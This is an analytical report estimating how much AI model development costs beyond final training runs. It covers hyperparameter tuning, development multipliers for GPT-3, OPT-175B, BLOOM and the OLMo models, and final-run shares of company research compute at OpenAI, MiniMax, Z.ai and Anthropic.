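Good small-scale tuning doesn't guarantee a stable large run either. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) recounts that Google's engineers had to return to earlier saved copies of PaLM after its training diverged. Researchers have reproduced two kinds of large-scale instability in small models, which makes them cheaper to study, but *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the cause of sudden jumps in loss during large runs as an open problem.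 *K2-V2* (2025), the report on K2-Horizon's predecessor, says that most of these jumps came in the first 40% of training, and that the developers abandoned some stretches of the run and went back. Going back wastes little training if developers notice the problem in time. K2-Horizon's team saved a copy about every 250 steps, so returning to the latest one would waste at most 0.06% of the largest model's pretraining.

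There is much less evidence on transfer for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate as compute grows, and uses the curve to predict the results of longer runs. It leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including early results makes the fits unstable. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, reaching that point costs about $4,100, so testing 100 candidate settings would cost about $410,000 before any gave usable data.

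K2-Horizon's developers varied post-training across model sizes more than any other part of training. Their mathematics recipe made the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, settle on a narrow range of answers, so they alternated mathematics with coding. Small models also got stuck in repetitive loops more often. This suggests that a small model can be a poor stand-in for a large one in post-training, although it wasn't a controlled test of hyperparameter transfer.

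### When tuning adds a few per cent and when it adds whole runs

The published searches differ enormously in cost when measured against the run they served:

| Target model | Trials | Size of trial models | Cost, in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters (batch-size test only) | 54 | 0.2–0.4 billion | about 0.0005 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 467 | 0.04 billion | 0.065 |
| Zhou and colleagues' 12 billion | 28 | 0.55–3 billion | about 0.9 |
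| BERT-large, 0.35 billion | 256 | 0.013 billion | about 1 |
| Yang and colleagues' 0.7 billion | 20 | 0.7 billion, on 5–8% of the text | about 1.3 |

The K2-Horizon figure is a rough calculation from the models' dimensions and batch sizes. The figure for Zhou and colleagues assumes that they tried all seven learning rates at each of four sizes, and that a similar share of parameters was active in every model. Yang and colleagues put their search at 13%, but that counts only one run at each length, and they tried ten learning rates to find the best one.

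Tuning adds little to the training cost when the final model is far larger than the trial models and the developer trusts the rule for carrying settings from one to the other. Both conditions often hold when pretraining leading models, especially when a developer builds on an earlier recipe. Tuning adds the cost of whole training runs when the final model is small, as with BERT, or when the trial models have to be nearly as large as the final one.

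A developer with an untested optimiser or architecture may not trust the rule enough to go straight from tiny models to the final run. Trying five learning rates on a model a tenth the size, trained on a tenth as much text, costs 5% as much as the final run. With a third of the size and text, it costs 56% as much. Reinforcement learning could lead developers to run these larger trials.

Hyperparameter search alone doesn't have to raise the cost of pretraining a very large model several-fold, unless the developer runs the search on models close to full size.

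## How much GPT-3 and openly documented models cost beyond the final run

People have long disagreed about whether tuning made GPT-3 several times more expensive. On the forum LessWrong, Mati Roy quoted a warning that trial and error and hyperparameter tuning "would probably increase the cost several-fold" above Lambda's estimate of $4.6 million. Gwern replied that OpenAI had done its tuning on much smaller models and may well have trained the largest one only once.

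The warning comes from Ben Dickson's article on OpenAI's move into commercial products, written for TechTalks and republished by TNW, a technology news site. The article gives no figure for "several-fold".

Gwern gave three reasons for concluding that people were substantially inflating GPT-3's cost. First, OpenAI did its scaling-law research to work out how to train the largest model it could afford without repeated attempts at full size. Second, the GPT-3 paper doesn't discuss hyperparameter tuning. Third, OpenAI left a known mistake in the training data because correcting it would have meant training the model again.

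### What the GPT-3 paper supports

OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* mostly supports Gwern on where GPT-3's settings came from. The team reused GPT-2's architecture but changed the attention pattern. It chose each model's exact dimensions to divide the work efficiently among the chips, because earlier research had suggested that these dimensions made little difference to the loss within a fairly broad range.

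For the batch size, the team measured the gradient noise scale during training. This shows how much the corrections calculated from different pieces of text disagree. If they disagree a lot, averaging over a larger batch is worthwhile, so the measurement can take the place of much of a search. The team also relied on earlier findings that larger models can usually use larger batches but need lower learning rates:

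| Parameters, billion | Batch size, million tokens | Learning rate | Training compute, share of the largest model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0.07% |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.2% |
| 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.00025 | 0.4% |
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.7% |
| 2.7 | 1 | 0.00016 | 1.5% |
| 6.7 | 2 | 0.00012 | 3.8% |
| 13 | 2 | 0.0001 | 7.4% |
| 175 | 3.2 | 0.00006 | 100% |

The learning rate falls with every increase in model size, and a separate search for each model would probably have given a less regular sequence. OpenAI doesn't seem to have tuned even the small models very hard, since Wen and colleagues later found a much better learning rate for a model of about 100 million parameters trained with the GPT-3 recipe. A full run at that size costs less than a thousandth as much as the final run, so OpenAI could have afforded hundreds of such runs.

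The loss of the finished models also fits Gwern's account. It departed only slightly from the trend set by earlier, smaller models, although the largest model used about 100 times more compute than the trend had covered. A close fit is expected if the extrapolated settings worked the first time, but it doesn't rule out earlier failures, because a team that needed three attempts would have published the successful one.

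The uncorrected mistake is weaker evidence of a single full training run than it looks. OpenAI tried to remove passages from the training text that overlapped with its tests, since a model that has already seen the answers can get inflated scores. A bug left some overlaps in, and OpenAI decided that retraining was too expensive. That decision makes another full run after the discovery very unlikely, but it is little evidence against earlier ones, because a team that had already paid for two attempts would have had even more reason not to pay for a third. Retraining would also have achieved little. OpenAI retested GPT-3 on versions of the benchmarks without the overlapping questions, and Li notes that most scores hardly changed.

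The lack of a section on tuning isn't strong evidence either, since researchers often under-report their experiments, as Schwartz and colleagues complained a year earlier. Gwern is probably right that OpenAI did little or no tuning at full size, and a single complete run is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown that there was only one.

The seven smaller models in the paper together took 4.5 × 10^22 operations to train, 14% of the final run, so K was at least 1.14. At Lambda's price, training them would have cost about $650,000. OpenAI trained them partly to prepare for the largest model and partly to test whether loss falls smoothly as models grow. Cottier and colleagues think the true K was almost certainly higher, because this minimum leaves out failed runs and all other experiments.

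### Cottier's estimate of $49 million

Ben Cottier estimated in 2022 that computing for the whole GPT-3 project cost $49 million, with a 90% range of $15 million to $130 million, and that the final run cost $12 million. Lambda's estimate for the final run was only $4.6 million. Most of the difference between the two final-run estimates comes from Cottier's higher rental price, so his $49 million is not directly comparable with Lambda's figure.

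Dividing $49 million by $12 million gives a K of about 4, but Cottier's central estimate of K was 3, with a 90% range of 2 to 5. The discrepancy probably comes from averaging. Both the cost of the final run and K have long upper tails, which pull their averages above their central values. If each follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with Cottier's range, the average final run costs about $15 million and the average K is about 3.3. The product of these averages is about $50 million, while the product of the central values is $36 million.

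Cottier had no records of OpenAI's experiments and based the range on intuition and the opinion of one expert, a researcher at an industrial AI lab who had worked with large language models. The researcher thought preliminary work almost certainly took at least as much compute as the final run, which makes K at least 2, and would not have been shocked by ten times as much for a team learning to build such a model from scratch. Cottier assumed that OpenAI was closer to the experienced end, and chose 5 as the upper limit because it is roughly halfway between 2 and 10 on a logarithmic scale. The central value of 3 is roughly halfway between 2 and 5 on the same scale.

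On this view, K partly reflects how much a team already knows. Cottier thought that to copy GPT-3 with a K of 2, a team would need to know almost exactly how to train the model successfully on the first attempt. A less experienced group with a K of 5 could still succeed, but would need a much larger budget.

Two years later, Cottier and colleagues lowered the central estimate to 2.2 and widened the range to between 1.2 and 4. They had more evidence by then, though still not much:

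- the smaller GPT-3 models, which give the minimum of 1.14
- a statement by the developers of Meta's OPT-175B that the total cost was about twice that of the largest run
- the BLOOM project, which spent about 63% of its compute outside the largest model's run
- an estimate that Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole used one unit of computing for experiments for every two units for training

The last ratio implies a K of 1.5, but its "training" part includes further tuning and retraining, so K for a single final run would be higher. Cottier and colleagues considered the Meta and BLOOM cases the most informative and chose a K near 2. They set the upper limit at 4 because a developer might need several large experiments before the final run.

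Multiplying Lambda's $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3's final run by a K of 2.2 gives a total of about $10 million, and the range of K from 1.2 to 4 gives $5.5 million to $18.4 million. The total could therefore be "several-fold" the cost of the final run, but that is at the high end of the later estimate.

### How one full-size run could go with a K of 4

A project can train its largest model once and still have a K of 4 if it spends three times the cost of that run on other work. For GPT-3 at Lambda's price, that other work would cost $13.8 million.

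The published smaller models account for 0.14 of a final run. If the rest went into models with 13 billion parameters, each trained on the full 300 billion tokens, OpenAI would have needed 39 more of them:

1 + 0.14 + 39 × 0.074 ≈ 4

Fewer additional runs are needed if small runs use chips less efficiently. If all the experiments got half as many operations per dollar as the final run, about 18 additional runs would be enough. OpenAI could also have started training the 175-billion-parameter model several times and stopped early. Ten starts that each covered 5% of the training would add 0.5 to K, with still only one completed run.

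Testing the finished model can't explain much of the gap. Answering a test question takes only a forward pass, and a million questions that each fill the 2,048-token context would take about 0.2% of the final run's operations.

A K of 4 is therefore compatible with Gwern's single run, but only if OpenAI did a great deal of work that the paper doesn't mention. For a K of 2, OpenAI would have needed about 12 additional 13-billion-parameter runs at equal efficiency, or fewer of them plus some false starts at full size. A K of 2 seems easier to reconcile with a team that relied heavily on extrapolation, and it is close to the 2024 estimate.

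The estimate also depends on how much of OpenAI's earlier scaling-law research to count as a cost of GPT-3. Counting all of it would overstate K, because the research also informed other models. Leaving it out would understate what a newcomer would have spent to build GPT-3.

### What knowing the settings would save

Cottier estimated the cost of tuning separately, to work out how much OpenAI had helped competitors by publishing GPT-3's hyperparameters. A researcher at an industrial lab guessed that tuning, done mainly on small models, took about 10% of a project's compute, and was sure it took between 1% and 30%.

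Cottier estimated that hyperparameter tuning for a new GPT-3-like model would take 16% of total compute, with a 90% range of 3% to 40%. This is higher than the researcher's estimate because Cottier thought some settings might need testing over a large part of a full-length run. If total compute is three times the final run's compute (K = 3), tuning uses 0.48 times as much compute as the final run. The other experiments, failures and tests use 1.52 times as much as the final run, or about three times as much as tuning. At Lambda's price, tuning would have added $2.2 million to the final run's $4.6 million.

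Knowing GPT-3's hyperparameters would save a replicator less than the full cost of tuning, because other developers had published settings for similar models. Without GPT-3's settings, a replicator could have started from those and searched less widely. Cottier therefore halved the estimated saving, to about 8% of total compute, with a 90% range of 1% to 20%. For a project the size of OPT-175B, that is about $440,000, with a range of $68,000 to $1.6 million.

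GPT-NeoX-20B is a 20-billion-parameter model from 2022 by EleutherAI, an independent research collective. EleutherAI couldn't afford a hyperparameter search at that size, so it based the model's hyperparameters on GPT-3's. Cottier's best guess is that this shortened the project by two weeks.

These figures are based on two people's judgement, so they can't establish how much OpenAI spent. But they suggest that the usual warning overemphasizes tuning. Even if GPT-3's total cost was several times $4.6 million, most of the extra money was probably spent on things other than tuning.

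### GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM

Other developers have published more about their experiments than OpenAI did. EleutherAI reported the hours of computing it used for GPT-NeoX-20B. About a third went to preliminary work and the rest to the final run, so K, the ratio of total computing to that of the final run, was about 1.5.

EleutherAI's K of 1.5 is unusually low, and the team's earlier work helps to explain it. Stella Biderman, one of the main contributors, told Cottier that the group had already trained several models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters and one with 6 billion. It had also consulted researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Biderman said that the team had too little compute to test as much as it should have, and had probably been a bit lucky. K excludes the cost of the earlier models, though they gave EleutherAI much of the experience it needed.

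Meta built OPT-175B as a copy of GPT-3 and released it in May 2022. In 2022, Cottier estimated that the project cost $6 million, with a 90% range of $4 million to $10 million, and that the final run cost $1.7 million. The ratio of about 3.5 isn't a measurement of K, because Cottier calculated the total with the same assumed multiplier as for GPT-3.

The developers' statement that the total cost was roughly twice that of the largest run is better evidence, and the project's length is consistent with it. Final training took 33 days, and the project lasted 78 days. If Meta had used as many chips around the clock for the whole project as it did for final training, K would have been 78 / 33, or about 2.4. For K to reach 3.5, Meta would have had to use more chips at other times than during final training, or do a lot of computing outside those 78 days.

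Meta's engineers documented their work on OPT-175B in a 114-page logbook. Some of their early tuning runs were wasted because of a problem they noticed only later, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes. A budget that lists only planned trials would omit the cost of such runs. The logbook makes OPT-175B one of the best-documented models of its size, but the published totals do not separate tuning from other experiments.

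In their carbon accounts for BLOOM, Alexandra Luccioni and colleagues recorded the project's energy use, including power drawn by idle machines, and the emissions from making the hardware. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, which makes K about 2.7. Cottier and colleagues used this 37% share in their cost comparison.

Much of the other 63% went to smaller BLOOM models. Cottier and colleagues count these in full, which makes sense if they were preparation for the largest model. Treating them as products in their own right would give a lower K for the largest model.

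Hardware failures probably added little to the cost of training. The largest BLOOM model took about 1.16 million chip-hours on 384 chips, or 126 days, with one or two hardware failures a week. If the whole cluster lost three hours to each failure, the total would be 2% to 4% of the run. Other kinds of failure, such as a design that trains badly, can waste much more.

### OLMo: hundreds of short trials on large models

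The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) develops the OLMo models and publishes unusually complete information about them, including direct measurements of its experiments. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports the energy used for models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. The institute's researchers and their collaborators logged the chips' power draw more than once a second on one server in each run and scaled it up to all the servers.

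Development took 459 megawatt-hours and the final runs took 913. K was therefore 1 + 459 / 913, or about 1.5, measured in energy.

The 459 megawatt-hours powered 813 runs. The team used these runs to make training more stable, compare ways of setting the initial weights, and test recipes for mid-training, a late stage in which a model trains on a smaller amount of carefully chosen text. It also ran scaling-law experiments to choose hyperparameters and mixtures of training text. Morrison and colleagues give totals by model size but not by purpose, so the share of energy used for hyperparameter tuning is unknown.

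About 70% of the development energy went to models with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. These were as large as the main final models, but most of the trials must have been very short:

| Model | Development runs | Development energy, MWh | Energy of one final run, MWh | Average trial, share of that final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 375 | 196 | 157 (OLMo 2 7B) | 0.3% |
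| 13 billion parameters | 156 | 116 | 230 (OLMo 2 13B) | 0.3% |
| Mixture of experts, 1 billion active | 35 | 19 | 54 (OLMoE) | 1% |

A developer can run short trials at full size instead of tuning on small models. The developer then doesn't need a rule for applying small-model results to a larger model, but still has to judge how well early results predict the outcome of a full run.

The line between final runs and development is not entirely clear in these figures. The 913 megawatt-hours for final runs include 84 that AI2 used to train six models for internal experiments and never released. Counting those 84 as development raises K to about 1.7. The final-run total also covers several generations of models, so a single set of experiments could serve more than one generation.

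### Olmo 3: a multiplier of 5.6

AI2's next family, Olmo 3, had a much higher K. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports 8.34 million GPU-hours for the whole project, of which 1.49 million went to final runs, so K was 5.6. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour used earlier, the final runs would cost $4.1 million and the whole project $22.8 million.

Olmo 3 has models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each comes in an "Instruct" version, which follows instructions, and a "Think" version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. The published hours show which stages raised K:

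| Stage | Final runs, thousand GPU-hours | Development, thousand GPU-hours | Added to K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285 | 2,790 | 1.88 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62 | 2,419 | 1.63 |
| Training on example answers | 21 | 278 | 0.19 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 2 | 65 | 0.04 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115 | 1,297 | 0.87 |
| Total | 1,485 | 6,850 | 4.61 |

The last column divides each stage's development hours by the hours of all its final runs. Pretraining experiments added the most hours, but only a little over twice as many as the final pretraining runs. In mid-training, development took 39 times as many hours as the final runs. The developers tried many data recipes, mixtures of subjects and orders of presentation. This took 2.4 million hours, enough for about 500 mid-training runs of the 7-billion-parameter model.

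Reinforcement learning was expensive both to test and to run. Its development took about 13 or 14 times as many hours as the final reinforcement-learning run for the 32-billion-parameter Think model. The developers used those hours to try different hyperparameters and different ways of generating and scoring answers.

Much of that chip time went to generating text or waiting for it, rather than to training arithmetic. The models wrote attempts averaging more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about eight times as long as the training step that followed, so the chips assigned to training were idle about three quarters of the time.

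The table doesn't show how much of the 5.6 comes from tuning, because Morrison and colleagues combine hyperparameter searches with failed runs, data experiments and ablations (tests that remove or change one component to see what it contributes). A small amount of tuning also counts as a final run, because AI2 trained the 32-billion-parameter model on example reasoning twice, with different learning rates, and merged the results.

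The figure of 5.6 excludes another 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, which AI2 used to generate synthetic training data and select tasks for reinforcement learning. Hours on different chips aren't directly comparable, but emissions are. The final runs caused 647 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, development 2,757 tonnes and data generation 675 tonnes. Measured by emissions, K is 5.3 without data generation and 6.3 with it.

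### Why the OLMo multiplier rose

Development's share of compute rose more from OLMo to Olmo 3 than the 2026 paper suggests. Morrison and colleagues compare Olmo 3's share of 82% with about 50% of total compute in their earlier work. But the 50% in their 2025 paper was relative to the final runs, which is equivalent to only a third of the total. K therefore rose from about 1.5 to above 5. The first figure is based on energy and the second on chip-hours, but Olmo 3's K is still 5.2 when measured by energy.

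The researchers attribute the rise to the number of training stages. A developer who only pretrains a model has one major round of experiments, while Olmo 3 had at least six. This must be part of the explanation, but the ratio for pretraining also rose. Olmo 3's pretraining alone has a K of 3.2, about twice the figure for the whole earlier project.

The number of final models may account for some of the difference. In AI2's earlier total, development costs were spread over 13 final runs, while Olmo 3's pretraining experiments supported only two base models. The Olmo 3 team may also have explored more options. The published totals aren't enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

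Olmo 3's K is a poor guide to what OpenAI spent on GPT-3, because GPT-3 had no comparable mid-training or reinforcement learning. K is more relevant to models with long post-training, but applying the same value to them would still be risky, because the largest Olmo 3 model took only about four times as many operations to pretrain as GPT-3. A developer whose final run is hundreds of times larger can't afford to repeat it several times, but may need much larger experiments before starting it.

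### Multipliers by project

Few developers publish enough to calculate K. Morrison and colleagues ask developers to report at least a development multiplier alongside the cost of the final run. The estimates below use different units and count different work, so small differences between them mean little. None of the projects with measured totals reports tuning separately.

| Project | K | Basis | Tuning's part of K |
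|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, minimum | 1.14 | Operations; final run and seven smaller models only | Not counted |
| GPT-3, Cottier in 2022 | 3 (range 2–5) | Expert opinion and judgement | About 0.5, by a separate rough estimate |
| GPT-3, Cottier and colleagues in 2024 | 2.2 (range 1.2–4) | Evidence from several projects | Not separated |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 1.5 | Reported hours of computing; earlier models left out | Not separated; settings based on GPT-3's |
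| OPT-175B | About 2 | Developers' estimate of total cost | Not separated; some trials wasted |
| BLOOM | 2.7 | Energy; includes smaller models | Not separated |
| OLMo models to early 2025 | 1.5 | Energy; mainly pretraining | Not separated |
| Olmo 3 | 5.6 | GPU-hours; all training stages, without data generation | Not separated |

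## What company accounts say about experiments and final runs

A company's total spending is easier to find than the cost of a single project, because investors see it and some of the figures reach the press or a stock exchange. A top-down estimate starts from that total. It takes a company's research compute for some period, estimates the final runs of the models the company released at about that time, and divides:

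final-run share = cost of final runs of released models / research compute

In this fraction, the research compute figure is what the company spent or projected it would spend, while the cost of the final runs is an outsider's estimate based on uncertain figures for operations, utilisation and prices. The estimate uses market prices, so if a company paid less than the market rate for its chips, the calculated share for final runs is too high.

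### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2024 is partly a guess. Epoch AI started with the $3 billion listed for "training" in the investor documents and added an estimate of other research spending. The accounts showed $1 billion for this research, but OpenAI had spread the cost over "multiple years", so actual spending in 2024 must have been higher. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and doubled it to $2 billion. Assuming three years would make the total $6 billion.

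The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections, but the totals fit other evidence. OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and reportedly made a large loss, and the $1.8 billion it spent on serving users implies a plausible margin of about 50%. OpenAI also owned very few chips in 2024, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the computing it did.

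Companies release a model some months after paying for most of the work on it. Epoch AI therefore matched OpenAI's spending in 2024 with the models it released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025, one quarter later. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive of these, and Epoch AI estimated its cost from the following ranges:

| Input for GPT-4.5 | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
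|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of the run, days | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |

The geometric middle of each range gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 = $390 million.

That is about four fifths of the roughly $480 million that Epoch AI estimates for all the final runs. The evidence for the number of chips includes satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona.

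The other models affect the final-run share much less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and a run in the middle of that range would cost about $30 million at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour. For the o-series, OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model. This is a weak assumption, but even if the extra training had cost as much as GPT-4o, the final-run share would rise by less than one percentage point.

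The estimate of GPT-4.5's cost could change the result more. If the errors in its three inputs are independent, the cost has an 80% range of roughly $200 million to $750 million, which would put OpenAI's final-run share between 6% and 17%. Epoch AI's central figure is 9.6%.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

One company in one year could easily be unusual. In March 2026 Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-exchange documents give their research compute directly. Both companies also publish most of their models, which makes the final runs easier to estimate:

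| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | January–December 2024 | October 2024–September 2025 | July 2024–June 2025 |
| Research compute, $ million | 5,000 | 141 | 216 |
| Release dates of models counted | April 2024–March 2025 | January–December 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 |
| Final runs, $ million | 480 | 32 | 27 |
| Final-run share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Research compute per dollar of final runs | $10 | $4 | $8 |

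The dollar figures for final runs are calculated from the shares. When a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, Denain and Wu count the base model's training only once.

To convert operations into dollars, they assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining. The utilisation is lower than Epoch AI's usual figure because the two companies' H800 chips have slower memory and slower connections than the H100. They combined the uncertainties in a simulation with 50,000 draws. Each draw used the same price and utilisation for every model, since they reasoned that these depend mostly on the market and the period, so the errors don't average out across models. Even with the number of operations held fixed, uncertainty in these two inputs gives an 80% range of about 7% to 21% for Z.ai.

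Utilisation during reinforcement learning is even less certain. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. At the lower range, the same amount of reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much.

MiniMax's final-run share depends heavily on the cost of Hailuo 02, a video-generation model. MiniMax didn't publish enough to determine the model's training compute, so Denain and Wu estimated a cost of $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training their commercially important models. Across that range, MiniMax's final-run share would vary from about 16% to 48%.

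Leaving out the Hailuo models altogether lowers the share to 12.2%, close to the figures for OpenAI and Z.ai. But the total still includes the research behind those video models, so 12.2% is too low for MiniMax's other models. If video also took up 32.7% of the research compute, the other models' share would be about 18%.

Denain and Wu's spending totals may also be too low, which would make the final-run shares too high. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid other companies for computing, because its documents don't separate the cost of research on its own machines. Both totals also look low next to Epoch AI's separate breakdown of MiniMax's and Z.ai's expenses. That breakdown lists $142 million of research compute for MiniMax in January–September 2025 alone, which leaves nothing for the other quarter in Denain and Wu's period. It lists $183 million for Z.ai in the first half of 2025, which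 leaves only $33 million for the half-year before. If MiniMax spent as much in the missing quarter as it averaged in the other three, its final-run share would fall from 22.6% to about 17%.

None of these corrections would make final runs most of the spending. Even with Hailuo 02 at the top of its range, more than half of MiniMax's research compute went to work other than final runs.

### Why the ratios are not development multipliers

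Multiplying the cost of a final run by 10, 8 or 4 would usually greatly overestimate the cost of developing a model, because companies also use research compute for basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models.

Applying a multiplier from single projects to OpenAI's accounts shows how much of its spending could have gone to such work. If K was 2.2, the central estimate that Cottier and colleagues use for leading models, developing the models in Epoch AI's count cost about $1.1 billion, and $3.9 billion went to other things. If K was 5.6, as for Olmo 3, development cost $2.7 billion and $2.3 billion went to other things. Both values of K are compatible with a company-wide ratio of 10, so we can't use that ratio to determine which is right.

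None of the accounts has a separate line for tuning. Cottier roughly estimated that tuning took 16% of the GPT-3 project's compute. If the share was the same for OpenAI's 2024 models and K was 2.2, tuning them cost about $170 million, or 3% of the company's spending on research compute. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a ratio of 10 can be a poor guide to the cost of a hyperparameter search.

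Rapid growth also raises the ratios. A growing company's research bill includes early work for larger models whose final runs happen in later years, so the choice of a one-quarter offset matters. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, matching the same models with spending one quarter earlier would lower the research total from $5 billion to $3.8 billion, raise the final-run share to about 13% and cut the ratio from 10 to 8.

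The ratios also compare dollars, not operations. If OpenAI performed half as many operations per dollar in its other research as in its final runs, its ratio measured in operations would be under 6.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI's share for 2024 still holds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly seven times its 2024 total. The final run of GPT-6 Astra, estimated earlier at $1.8 billion from H100 rental prices, would be less than 4% of that. Even if half of the $50 billion went on serving users, the run would be only about 7% of the rest. OpenAI's other final runs would add to this, but final runs don't look likely to take up most of the 2026 budget.

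### Anthropic's share-offering filing

Denain and Wu hoped that more companies would soon publish accounts as they went public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October, is the first large example since then. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the six months to 30 June, when revenue was $16.286 billion.

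*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in half a year went to research, and less than a third to serving customers. If everything else was research, Anthropic spent more than $5.9 billion on research compute in those six months, compared with a reported $4.1 billion in all of 2025.

This split puts final runs and experiments in the same category, so the share spent on final runs can't be calculated from it. Later analyses use similarly broad categories. You's analysis tracks the company's total compute spending, which was $433 million in 2023. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats research compute as a single quantity.

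Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations. At the H100 price and utilisation used earlier, each of those final runs would have cost less than about $190 million. Five runs at that limit would cost $950 million, or 16% of the half-year's $6 billion of research compute. But a single run of 10^27 operations, the speculative figure for Mythos, would cost $1.9 billion, or nearly a third. The share of Anthropic's research compute that went to final runs could therefore be similar to OpenAI's in 2024 or several times higher, depending on how large the models above 10^26 operations were and when Anthropic trained them.

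Price changes make it harder to compare compute spending between periods. Sacra, a research firm that covers technology companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. The third quarter cost more than the previous two together. Anthropic attributed a fall in its profit margin that quarter mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices, so some of the increase in spending came from higher prices rather than more chip-hours.

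Tadepalli's argument also suggests a reason why research compute might keep growing faster than final runs. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers get more done with the help of AI has an incentive to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli illustrates this with a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

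Doubling labour alone raises the rate of progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. The formula does not require larger final runs. It is unknown whether Anthropic's final-run share has fallen.

### A week of Anthropic's research compute

In September 2026 Anthropic published a different breakdown of its research compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to give the public a way to follow AI development. Anthropic said it included compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

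IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. The share was about 12% for the part of the research that relies on AI to do the work. Anthropic calls these shares conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute for its safety classifiers, which it counts separately. It adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so its share of compute understates the effort that goes into it.

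At the first-half rate of at least $6 billion in 26 weeks, 6% is about $14 million a week. The other 94% includes final runs, experiments and everything else, so the snapshot doesn't help estimate the final-run share or K. A single week would also be a poor basis for estimating them, because a final run can take months and the share would look very high or close to zero depending on whether one was under way.

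The snapshot points to spending on AI-led research, which barely existed when OpenAI trained GPT-3. Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Running models to write code and analyse results takes compute. If a company counts that compute as research, its ratio of research compute to final-run compute rises even if it runs no more experiments.

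Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes and says that comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent checks. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. If the evaluators also recorded the hours of each final run, estimates of the final run's share would no longer depend on guesses about model size.

### The half-billion-dollar estimate for GPT-4

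People argued about the gap between what a company spends and what its final runs cost well before Epoch AI measured it. *Report on Frontier Model Training* (Edelman, 2023) estimated that GPT-4 cost about half a billion dollars, although renting the hardware for the final run on a long contract would have cost about $60 million.

Edelman defined the cost as the purchase price of all the hardware needed for the run, plus staff, energy and other operating expenses while the company designed and trained the model. The main evidence was a leaked projection of OpenAI's expenses for 2022, the year it trained GPT-4, which included $416 million for computing and data and $89 million for staff. A rough calculation of the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware also gave about $500 million. Edelman attributed 80% of the total to hardware, 18% to staff and 2% to power.

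Most analysts used rental prices instead. Edelman objected that the lowest rental prices are only available with commitments of several years, which cover most of the hardware's useful life. Such a contract is more like buying the hardware on credit than renting it, and the company has to keep paying after the model is finished.

A reader replied that this made the total cost of training compute about seven times that of the final run. The reader thought it possible that a company would spend two or three times as much, but found it hard to believe that it would use 86% of its compute on testing before the run.

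Later data weaken this objection, at least as a claim about how companies spend. Research other than final runs took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, about 88% of Z.ai's and about 77% of MiniMax's. If a company's compute bill is seven times the cost of its final runs, everything else makes up about 86% of the bill, which is within that range. The ratio for research alone was probably a little lower than seven in 2022, because the $416 million also covered data and serving users.

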